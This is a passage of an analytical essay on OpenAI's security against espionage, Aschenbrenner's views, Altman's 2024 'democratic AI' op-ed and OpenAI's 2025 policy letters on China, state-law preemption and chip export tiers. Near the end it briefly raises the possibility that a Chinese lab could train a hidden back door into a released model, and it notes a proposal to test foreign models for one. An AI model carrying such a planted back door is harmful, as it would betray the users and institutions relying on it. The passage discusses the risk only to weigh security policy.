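Aschenbrenner compared stealing an advanced model's weights to making a replica of the atomic bomb. He didn't think such theft mattered much in 2024, because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wasn't worth stealing. But defences against theft by a state would take years to build, and he expected AGI by about 2027, so he wanted the labs to start at once.

He thought people underrated the other target, algorithmic secrets, which are the methods that let a lab train a better model with the same hardware. He estimated that improvements in these methods were equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a lab with a three-year lead in methods could match a competitor that had about 32 times as much hardware, but it would lose most of that advantage if the competitor stole its methods.

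On Aschenbrenner's view, the 2023 breach looks worse than OpenAI's executives judged it to be. The hacker took design details from researchers' conversations, which are much closer to what he meant by secrets than model weights are. The hacker did not get the weights, but Aschenbrenner considered their theft the smaller loss at that time. The value of the stolen details is unknown.

Patel questioned the value of secrets. He argued that if the crucial idea would fit on the back of a napkin, Chinese researchers would soon think of it themselves, and if it lay in a great researcher's intuition, a spy couldn't copy it. Inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. Aschenbrenner replied with an example from the Second World War. The physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor but, under pressure from colleagues, didn't publish. German scientists had concluded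 from faulty measurements that it wouldn't work, so they stayed with heavy water and fell far behind. One withheld result can evidently matter a great deal, though the Germans' earlier mistake also contributed.

Aschenbrenner's argument required a lead of only a year or two. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that systems might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year. He also wanted the lead for safety. He argued that a country three months ahead of China would have to keep going at full speed, while one with a comfortable margin could stop and spend more of its computing power on controlling the AI it had built.

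This is close to the worry in OpenAI's Charter that a race in the late stages of AI development would leave no time for precautions, but Aschenbrenner's remedy is a bigger lead. That works only if the leader spends its lead on safety, and he gave a reason to doubt that it would. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to superalignment and, he said, decided not to keep the promise. He also complained that the company called security its first priority and then put other things ahead of it.

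Others were less worried about theft in 2024. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm if someone else got it. This doesn't conflict with Aschenbrenner's view, because she was talking about the models of mid-2024 and he was talking about future ones. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said it was "not crazy" to think China would soon be ahead, in which case protecting American secrets would do little good.

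### Why OpenAI couldn't screen by nationality

Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to keep people out because of their nationality, as The Star notes, which limits how it can respond to fears of Chinese espionage. Refusing to hire Chinese people could also deprive the company of talent, since by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Policy researchers have warned that barring foreigners from American projects could slow those projects considerably. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this brought some risks it would have to work out.

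The company can still check individuals. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI were looking more closely at staff and applicants. Asia Financial links this to two years of increasingly urgent warnings from Washington about Chinese espionage. The more these checks focus on Chinese applicants, the closer they come to screening by nationality.

Much of what Aschenbrenner wanted had nothing to do with nationality. He first asked for the precautions that trading firms already take to protect their strategies for years at a time. He thought labs would later need computing clusters cut off from the internet, guarded buildings and intensive security clearances for employees, all of which would require the government's help. The clearances would be hard to reconcile with Knight's hiring policy, because the United States generally grants them only to citizens.

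### Pressure from outside

Fears of espionage at OpenAI became public in March 2024, about a month before Aschenbrenner lost his job. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote that American AI labs were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and that the obvious conclusion was to nationalise OpenAI immediately. He was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research.

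Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* that Andreessen raised nationalisation only to show what the case for secrecy implied. He argued that if AGI really resembled the atomic bomb, a startup had no business holding it. He thought that absurd, so he wanted labs to be more open. He called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians", four months before Altman used a similar word for governments like China's. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's technology, but he was suing the company at the time. Neither man offered inside knowledge of its defences.

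More solid evidence that AI secrets were a target came the same week, when the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China (Fortune, 2024). According to Aschenbrenner, Ding only had to paste the code into Apple's notes app and export it as a PDF. He thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, yet it had failed to stop this.

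In May 2024, OpenAI received a tip that a suspected China-based group was sending OpenAI employees emails with malicious attachments. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help, and opening the attachment would have installed software that let the group take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, describes these as failed attempts and explains that the company's controls kept the emails out of corporate inboxes. Fortune (2024) noted in its report on the disclosure that China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. OpenAI itself attributed the emails to a specific group, with help from outside security firms, but it never made such a claim about the 2023 hacker.

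In June, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had inadequate protection against espionage, according to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* (2024). The report supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about security, but it also suggests that OpenAI was typical of the industry.

### OpenAI's security measures from 2024 to 2026

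On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman. On 13 June the company appointed Paul Nakasone to the board and the committee. Nakasone is a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying for the United States, and the military's Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) said one reason security mattered to its mission was to protect "sensitive model weights". It mentioned cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks but didn't mention China or any other state.

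When a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products (Roytburg, 2024). Snowden was worried about the US government, but someone who fears that Beijing will steal the model weights has good reason to want a former NSA director on the board.

In late June, OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would begin blocking their access to its API, which other companies' software uses to connect to OpenAI's models. China, Hong Kong and Macau were not on OpenAI's list of supported places, so the company was enforcing an existing policy, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. A spokeswoman said only that OpenAI was taking "additional steps" to block traffic from unsupported regions. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* adds that OpenAI hadn't explained why it left those places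 out.

Blocking the API makes it harder for Chinese firms to build products on OpenAI's models or to collect outputs for distillation, although they can try to get around the block by connecting through another country. It does nothing to stop a hacker or a dishonest employee. The block also created an opportunity for Chinese competitors, and Alibaba and Zhipu AI promptly invited the affected developers to switch to their own models.

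In July 2025, the Financial Times reported a much broader tightening of security. Employees could now work only on projects for which they had clearance, a practice OpenAI calls "tenting". During the development of o1, for example, people could discuss the model only with colleagues who also had access. According to The Decoder, the company had introduced biometric checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, partly to protect model weights. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the effort began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

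Design & Reuse reports that OpenAI told the newspaper it wasn't responding to any single incident. DeepSeek seems an unlikely reason for most of these measures, because OpenAI accused it of distillation, which requires only the answers that ChatGPT gives to customers, and fingerprint readers don't protect those answers. The measures look much more like the precautions Aschenbrenner had asked for in 2023. They also revived the worry, which human resources had reportedly raised with him, that fear of Chinese spies would encourage xenophobia.

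The latest known case has no reported connection with China. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. They later alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). This time OpenAI went to the FBI, Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

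### Did the episode change what OpenAI said about China?

The Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, three weeks before Altman's op-ed, which included proposals for protecting American labs from theft. The timing suggests that news of the breach might have influenced the op-ed, since Altman would have known that readers had just learned of a hack his company had kept quiet.

The events of 2023 suggest that the breach did not persuade OpenAI's leaders that China was the main danger. If it had, they would presumably have called the FBI, or at least welcomed the memo. Instead, executives decided that the breach wasn't a matter of national security, and an employee who insisted that Chinese theft was one got a warning, by his account. As late as June 2024, OpenAI's leaders announced a former NSA director's appointment without naming any foreign adversary.

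The argument about China was also older than the breach. Musk had made it in 2017, and Altman reportedly made it to intelligence officials the same year. By 2024 it was common in the other labs too. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's essays, *Situational Awareness*, repackaged what was already "common wisdom" in those labs. Aschenbrenner published the essays in June 2024, seven weeks before Altman's op-ed, and they circulated among policymakers and national security officials. A former OpenAI researcher credited their success partly to a mood that the United States needed to beat China. Altman was about to address many of the same readers, so the mood in Washington explains his change of subject at least as well as the 2023 breach does.

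The breach probably made security more pressing for OpenAI in July 2024, and it may have affected what Altman proposed. No public account quotes an OpenAI leader citing the breach as a reason for describing AI as a contest with China. Aschenbrenner had drawn a conclusion from that contest that the company didn't adopt. He had asked its leaders whether building the core infrastructure for AGI with authoritarian governments was consistent with the national interest, and he told Patel that clusters in the United Arab Emirates would make it easier for someone to steal the weights and ship them to China. In May 2025 OpenAI chose the Emirates as its first partner in building on "democratic AI rails".

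## Altman's July 2024 op-ed on who will control AI

Fourteen months before Altman called on the United States to make democratic AI prevail over authoritarian AI, he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a single international authority to oversee advanced AI projects worldwide. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short statement of 22 May about AI far more capable than AGI. They modelled the authority on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict what they released. The three thought that tracking computing power and electricity might make this workable.

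They also suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing ones, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Such a limit would have restricted OpenAI more than almost anyone else, since it had released GPT-4 only two months earlier. They named no rival country or company. They used the word "democratically" once, in saying that people around the world should "democratically" decide the limits on AI systems, and admitted that they didn't yet know how to arrange this.

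Altman sounded closer to his later position when he addressed US senators that May. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he called it essential to develop AI "with democratic values in mind" and committed OpenAI to helping maintain US leadership. But he also asked the senators to consider rules that OpenAI itself would have had to obey, including licensing or registration of the most capable models and joint oversight by several governments.

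On 10 June Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit supported by China's science ministry and the city government. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), he said that China had some of the world's best AI talent and that solving alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend, would take the best minds from everywhere. *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, reports that he pointed to the IAEA again, said he had "no illusions that this will be easy", and argued that great powers had managed to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times.

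The praise for Chinese talent is weak evidence of what Altman thought, because speakers tend to be polite to their hosts. The proposal is better evidence, because he had already made it to a global audience and, in outline, to the Senate. After he and his team visited 25 cities that spring, OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) described the policymakers they met as "supportive of exploring a global framework" for powerful future systems.

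### The argument of the op-ed

The Washington Post published Altman's *Who will control the future of AI?* on 25 July 2024. His argument has four steps.

1. The world has to choose between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads the benefits and opens access to them. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option."
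2. The United States is ahead, but authoritarian governments will spend enormous amounts to overtake it.
3. If they succeed, they will keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. They will force American and other companies to share user data, and they will find new ways to spy on their citizens and build more advanced cyberweapons.
4. A US-led coalition of like-minded countries therefore has to stay in front, and Americans need to get four big things right to keep it there.

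The second step is the easiest to accept, although Altman gave little evidence for it. He quoted Russian President Vladimir Putin's prediction that the winner in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and he cited China's goal of leading by 2030. Neither shows how close any government is to taking the lead. The New York Times' reporting that month on how close Chinese systems were to matching American ones would have been better evidence. DeepSeek's R1, which later made this claim much more persuasive, was released six months after the op-ed.

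The third step combines harms that depend on the lead in AI to very different degrees. A government can spy on its own citizens with last year's models, so keeping America a year ahead would do little to protect them. The lead matters more for cyberweapons, because the side with the better model might find flaws that the other side hasn't patched. Altman didn't explain how a lead would let a state obtain user data. A state can put pressure on companies that operate on its territory whether or not it leads in AI. To force a company in California to hand over data, it would need some other hold, such as control of a technology the company couldn't do without.

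Altman's prediction that authoritarian countries would hoard AI's benefits has held up badly in at least one respect. Chinese labs have since given away powerful open-weight models, including Kimi K3, while OpenAI, as he had told the Senate, offered its most powerful models only as a service, partly to protect its intellectual property. Openness is therefore a poor test for distinguishing the democratic future he described from the authoritarian one. But giving away models is not the same as sharing other benefits, such as medicine, and the labs that released them are companies, so this doesn't settle what Beijing would do with a commanding lead.

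### Who would pay for the four proposals, and who would gain

Altman wanted American companies, with the government's help, to build better defences against hackers trying to steal model weights or training data. OpenAI, whose 2023 breach had become public three weeks earlier, plainly needed them. The companies would do most of the work and get most of the benefit, since the defences would protect them from American competitors as well as Chinese spies. GZERO Media reported a comment by Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who wrote that Altman was worried about hackers taking training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies "stealing training data from the people who created it".

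His second proposal involved much more money. "Infrastructure is destiny", he wrote, and argued that installing fibre-optic cable and other broadband equipment early had put the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He wanted policymakers to work with industry to build far more data centres and power plants, and to invest in training researchers and engineers. He called for public-private partnerships but didn't say how the partners should divide the cost. Whatever the public paid would come from taxpayers or electricity customers. Builders would get jobs, and every large AI company would get computing power, which OpenAI needed as badly as any of them and which Sutskever had already wanted in 2017, when the rival was Google.

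Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman was trying to "position the AI sector as a national champion". He said every emerging technology industry tells Washington that it is essential to American power and therefore deserves a subsidy. The industry's interest in a subsidy is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false, because AI companies would be among those who gain from spending on computing power even if it really does decide who leads. Mitchell also objected that Altman had left out the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate.

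His third request was for a "coherent commercial diplomacy policy". He asked only for clarity about how the government meant to apply export controls, and for rules on which chips, data and code could sit in data centres abroad, though GZERO Media took this as a call for additional controls. Companies that hope to build overseas benefit from clear rules even when the rules are loose. That November, in its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, a letter to an agency of the Commerce Department, OpenAI said it wanted controls that countries designed together and that didn't "hinder the competitiveness of American companies". In the op-ed, Altman also thought that supplying open-source models to developers in coalition countries would strengthen America's position. OpenAI hadn't released a new open-weight language model in years, so other companies would have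 had to supply them.

Finally, he wanted new international arrangements for setting norms, with a place for poorer countries. One of his ideas was a fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". He didn't name donors, say what the protocols would contain, or require recipient countries to hold elections. The fund would benefit those countries and whoever sold them the chips and models.

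### Was there a third option?

In the op-ed, Altman wrote that setting norms for AI "will require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He brought up the IAEA again, now as "just one potential model". He also suggested linking the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were building, or following the model of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses.

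These proposals were much weaker than the ones Altman made in 2023. ICANN can't inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop training a model, and the safety institutes had no international power to do so either. Altman no longer called for an annual limit on the growth of AI capability. He had earlier proposed a system that included China as a participant, but now China was a country that the coalition would talk to.

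Altman could reply that the United States can lead and negotiate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA while they competed in nearly everything else, and a country may get better terms when it negotiates from the lead. On this reading, "no third option" is only a claim about who should lead. That position is reasonable, but it gives Washington much less reason to hurry. If the United States and China both accepted inspections and limits, a narrow Chinese lead would be less dangerous, and the United States could move more slowly.

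The hard part of any such agreement is detecting violations, since a government could try to hide a large training run. Altman and his co-authors had suggested tracking computing power and electricity to do this, and he had told the Beijing audience that countries would need to build trust "in a verifiable way". He may have concluded since then that China wouldn't agree or couldn't be trusted, but he didn't say so in the op-ed, and he gave no evidence that anyone had tried to negotiate an agreement. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, had told Global Times in 2023 that global rules would be difficult because some Americans were "hyping China threat with AI as a key battleground". If Wang was even partly right, articles like Altman's made cooperation less likely.

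OpenAI's founders had feared another possibility, that a private company would control AI. They were concerned with whether anyone could stop the people in charge, whereas Altman distinguished possible futures by country in the op-ed. If Google had built AGI first in 2018, that would have been a success for democratic AI by the op-ed's terms, because no authoritarian government would have been involved. Altman had tried to prevent that outcome in 2015.

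Altman had an answer to the older worry in 2023. He told the Senate that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, that investors' profits were capped, and that most directors were independent and held no equity. AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". That November the nonprofit's board dismissed him, but he was back within days. Whether or not the directors had good reasons, the episode showed that their formal control over the chief executive was hard to use. Altman mentioned none of these safeguards in the op-ed.

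An American company is still easier to hold accountable than the Chinese state. Americans can elect people who will regulate OpenAI, and its critics can sue it and write about it, while Chinese citizens have no comparable hold over the Communist Party. This makes private control in the United States the lesser danger, but only if legislators write rules that bind the companies. OpenAI conceded part of the point in its 2026 principles for national security work, where it wrote that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body".

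### The missing safety rules

Altman previewed the op-ed the day before it appeared, in a phone interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*. He was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing but didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He said the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win, and he wanted more "data centers and power and water and manufacturing" from state governments. He also said OpenAI would work proudly with whoever won the presidential election that November. The published account of the interview includes no request for a new safety law.

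GZERO Media suggested that the election explained the op-ed's timing. Kamala Harris had just entered the race and made it a toss-up, so Altman could no longer count on a Republican administration that would leave the industry alone. This is a guess based on the dates, though it fits his promise to work with either winner.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress to require AI companies to make their systems safe, criticized the op-ed the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls, but called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware", the industry's word for products that companies announce and never deliver. He said Altman was "not calling for any immediate regulation", but was asking for investments that would help his business and adding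 vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future.

Green-Lowe's group existed to campaign for such regulation, so it would probably have found most industry proposals inadequate. But he was right about the text. Altman mentioned "a particular focus on safety" when he discussed global norms, but he proposed no test that a developer would have to pass and no licence that it could lose, although he had suggested both to the Senate the previous year. The article was short, but Altman still included details as specific as coaxial cable.

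The omission looked less accidental after 21 August 2024, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, Wiener's bill to require safety precautions from developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI supported the aim of developing advanced AI safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate such models because AI was important for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

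A single national law might well be better than fifty state ones, but Congress had not passed one, so blocking the bill would leave the companies under neither kind of law. Some OpenAI employees thought the bill fairly mild and signed an open letter supporting it, which Kwon had told staff they were free to do. California's governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI had now used the contest with China to resist a rule as well as to ask for help.

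### From the op-ed to company policy

Lehane took over OpenAI's policy work that August. He had made his name in Bill Clinton's White House and later ran political campaigns for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, reports that he advised Altman during the boardroom crisis of November 2023, joined the company in early 2024 and then replaced Anna Makanju, who had led its policy team when Altman was asking the Senate to require licences. Lehane clearly repeated the op-ed's argument in one setting after another, but it is uncertain whether he was behind the change of message. He was already at OpenAI when the op-ed appeared, but no public evidence shows that he wrote any of it, and the company told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before he took the policy job.

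In mid-September Altman and other technology leaders discussed infrastructure at the White House, and the Biden administration then announced a coordinated push across government, as Meyer (2024) reported in Fortune. OpenAI followed the meeting with a document on the benefits of data centres that would each draw five gigawatts. Government Technology's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Massive Data Center Buildout* compares five gigawatts to the output of five nuclear reactors, or enough power for almost three million homes.

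The document opened with sentences from the op-ed but, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, changed the source of the danger from "nations or movements that don't share our values" to "China and other nations that don't share our values". OpenAI estimated that one such site would hold two million graphics processors, cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year. That cost was almost two-thirds of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time, and the company was thought to be losing money. This largely explains why OpenAI wanted the government involved.

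The company also promised about 40,000 jobs for each site. Around 4,000 people would work at the data centre itself, and most of the other jobs would be in construction or in businesses, such as restaurants, that served the new workers. Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear power company Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg News that as an engineer he didn't believe building on this scale was feasible, and certainly not soon enough to matter for national security. His doubts deserve some weight because he sells electricity to data centres and had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic.

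OpenAI was more restrained when it wrote about its own work for the military and intelligence agencies. When the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security on 24 October, OpenAI (2024) responded that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights, but it named no rival. It listed work it was already doing for government, including helping the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to improve cyber defence, and repeated that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to develop weapons. It also wanted oversight and clear guidelines for every national security use of AI. However, its own policy and national security teams would judge each proposed partnership, and OpenAI could rewrite the policies they applied. It published a new set of principles in July 2026.

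Six days later Lehane put the argument in its simplest form, telling Albergotti (2024) in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* that everything came down to "whether democratic AI is going to prevail over autocratic AI". He compared the moment to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where governments built a financial system around the US dollar, though he admitted the analogy was a little strained. He described circles of countries with the United States at the centre, then its closest intelligence partners, then NATO and its partners in Asia. The "swing states" beyond them, in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere, would have to choose between the US and China.

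In comparing AI to the dollar, Lehane was more open about American self-interest than he may sound. The Bretton Woods system gave member countries stability and gave the United States a world that ran on its currency. Under Lehane's plan, other governments would get good AI but come to depend on American companies for it, and he offered them no vote on how those companies ran it.

By 4 November, the day before the election, OpenAI had applied Altman's slogan to infrastructure funding. OpenAI told the Commerce Department in a letter that about $175 billion in global infrastructure funds had yet to be invested, and that the money would flow either to US-backed projects or to "China-backed projects that leverage AI to cement and expand autocratic power". The next sentence, "There is no third option", linked to the op-ed.

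This is a much weaker claim than the original. Investors could put the money into French data centres or Indian toll roads, or leave it where it was. OpenAI seems to have known this. Elsewhere in the same letter, it complained that foreign countries in general were attracting data centres with cheap energy and financial incentives, and warned only that the money might go to "our global competitors". The $175 billion figure was an outside estimate that OpenAI had commissioned.

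The slogan appeared again on 13 November, a week after Donald Trump's victory, in OpenAI's (2024) Infrastructure Blueprint for the whole country. This time the company had better evidence about China, because it cited what China had done. It pointed out that China was building 23 nuclear power plants while the United States was building only a handful, and that China had added as much nuclear capacity in ten years as the United States had in forty. These facts bear directly on who can power large data centres, though a country with plenty of electricity can still lack the best chips.

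OpenAI asked for special AI zones with faster permits, a national programme to build power lines and pipelines, and use of the Navy's experience with small reactors. It also wanted "government backstops", in which the state would commit to buying energy to reduce private investors' risk. If demand for AI fell short, taxpayers would still have to pay for that energy. OpenAI repeated the proposal for AI zones in its Economic Blueprint two months later.

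Lehane presented these plans the same day in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said that only two countries could build AI at scale, and that a victory for democratic AI meant "that the U.S. version prevails over the People's Republic of China version" (transcript, CSIS, *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI*, 2024). When a reporter asked whom OpenAI was talking to in the incoming administration, Lehane answered that his colleagues had spent a lot of time with both parties, including people in Trump's circle, and that infrastructure went beyond party politics.

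The Blueprint also proposed an alliance of countries to compete with China's. It would begin in the Western Hemisphere and might later extend to the Persian Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates and its neighbours could host AI data centres with safeguards for the technology. The Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies, but OpenAI evidently thought it could still help build AI "shaped by democratic values".

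## OpenAI's 2025 submissions to the White House

OpenAI had spent the autumn of 2024 asking Washington for power plants and data centres. In its Economic Blueprint of 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, it also asked for protection from state laws. The Blueprint's full text, *AI in America* (2025), proposed that companies building large language models be exempt from state rules about national security risks if they volunteered to work with federal agencies on testing their models for those risks.

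Lehane introduced the Blueprint by contrasting how Britain and the United States treated early cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag and limited cars to four miles an hour, while American governments built roads and the United States came to lead the industry. OpenAI wanted Washington to clear the way for AI similarly. But American states still license drivers and set speed limits, and carmakers have had to meet federal safety standards since the 1960s. If Washington treated AI developers like carmakers, it would make the tests mandatory.

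OpenAI mentioned China mainly when discussing money. It repeated its November claim that $175 billion in global funds would go to China-backed projects if the United States didn't attract them. eWeek reported that Lehane asked whether other countries would build "on U.S. rails or on CCP rails". The Decoder's *OpenAI paints China as AI bogeyman in America First pivot* is right about the patriotic tone, but OpenAI had already made many of these requests to the Biden administration. At least one proposal would have burdened OpenAI itself, by requiring AI companies to give computing power to public universities.

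The Trump administration then asked for ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) answered on 13 March with a 15-page letter covering five areas of policy, which OpenAI (2025) announced as "freedom-focused". DeepSeek had released R1 a week after the Blueprint. Lehane took R1 as a sign of how close the competition was, and wrote that its reasoning was at best equal to that of several American models. Trump seemed less worried than Lehane. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

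### The three democratic principles

Lehane's March submission repeated the January Blueprint's definition of democratic AI almost word for word. Its three principles are free and fair competition, freedom for developers and users to direct "our tools" within common-sense standards, and no government use of AI to amass power. The March version describes the standards as "technical", which leaves less room for rules about who may own a system or what they may use it for.

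The three principles do not include elections or public control of AI companies. A country with open markets and a restrained government could meet all three without holding a vote, while a democracy whose voters chose to put AGI under public ownership might fail the first. In 2023 Altman and his co-authors had wanted people around the world to decide the limits on AI "democratically", but the 2025 definition does not include that idea.

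The third principle distinguishes free societies from China most clearly, but Lehane proposed nothing that would hold the US government to it. He wanted federal agencies, including the military and intelligence services, to adopt AI much faster, and he asked for no limits on how they used it at home.

### Preemption of state laws

Lehane argued that state legislatures were giving China an advantage. He counted 781 AI bills introduced that year and said such laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Companies that joined would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts and "liability protections", including an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones.

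Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, agreed that the industry had good reason to fear a patchwork of laws. A think tank had counted 741 pending state bills the week before, and many overlapped. But his example was a pair of bills in Texas and California about discrimination by AI, which an exemption for frontier model security would not obviously cover, so the number of bills is a poor measure of the problem the exemption would solve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, read the request as immunity from all liability and called it incoherent, but Lehane never specified how far the protections would go.

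A company facing fifty sets of rules would prefer one set even if China had no AI industry. Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also asked for preemption of state laws, according to Just Security. Competition with China is a stronger argument for preemption when a Chinese developer can escape a rule that binds an American one. This can happen with open-weight models, because California can't make a lab in Hangzhou withdraw files already downloaded. But competition with China doesn't explain why the federal replacement should be voluntary, and Lehane didn't estimate how much any state law would slow an American lab.

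His own example of a bad state law was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. It would have required developers to protect their most powerful models from sophisticated attackers. If the main danger is that China steals American models, making such protection voluntary could increase that danger. *Star-Spangled AI*, a response to the Blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also argues that basic safeguards help the industry find customers, because hospitals, schools and banks have to trust AI before they will use it widely.

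### Exporting to three tiers of countries

In its last days the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced American chips freely, while others, including Poland and Israel, faced caps. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but let many more countries into the top one.

Under Lehane's scheme, countries that committed to democratic AI principles could join Tier I and buy without caps. Tier II would contain only countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III, and they could work their way up. Tier III would be China and a few countries aligned with it, which could not have American AI. Lehane described the plan in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable part was every country that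 preferred to build on "democratic rails".

This request depends on China more than any other in the letter, since without China the United States would have much less reason to ration chips. But the rivalry supports both looser and tighter rules. A country that can't buy from Nvidia may turn to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the Ascend AI chips, so the US has a reason to sell widely. But each new country with unlimited chips also gives smugglers another place from which to send them to China. Lehane's answer was to keep countries with bad records in Tier II. That would miss a country that had no bad record only because it had never owned enough advanced chips for anyone to smuggle.

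The political test for Tier I was that a government deploy AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". Lehane didn't propose anyone to check this, and he didn't require that the government be elected. OpenAI announced its partnership with the United Arab Emirates that May.

Lehane also suggested tightening controls on chips that China could use to run models on a large scale or to improve them through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Anthropic urged immediate action on one such chip, Nvidia's H20, The Decoder reported. But the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that the controls were hurting American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to Just Security.

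### What the proposed ban covered

Lehane's letter does not ask the government to ban DeepSeek, although several commentators concluded that OpenAI wanted it to. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* describes a ban covering governments, the military and intelligence services.

The relevant words are in Lehane's list of what "security requirements could include" for data centres in Tier I countries, to protect American intellectual property. One item is a ban on using Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks", for example by exposing intellectual property to theft. TechRadar's version may have come from the item above it, which would stop those data centres from dealing with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries.

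The item doesn't mention DeepSeek, and it wouldn't affect someone running a Chinese model on a home computer. The grammar leaves it unclear whether Lehane meant all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy and create risks. The Internet Governance Project took him to mean all of them. Elsewhere in the letter, he called for "global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the CCP, but his example was Huawei's chips.

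A ban limited to data centres could still have affected many people. The full version of R1 is far too big for an ordinary laptop, so most people who want it have to use it through a data centre. If cloud companies in allied countries had been unable to host it, some of their customers would probably have switched to DeepSeek's own service, which stores their data in China, and their privacy would have been worse as a result.

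The security argument is more convincing for chips than for downloaded models. thezvi pointed out that DeepSeek can't change a model that someone has already downloaded, or take data from people who run their own copies. But DeepSeek could have trained a hidden flaw into the model before release, or Beijing might make it put one in the next version, if the state has as much control over the company as Lehane alleged. Testing is the obvious precaution, and Lehane also proposed that the government examine foreign models for back doors.

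### Fair use of copyrighted works

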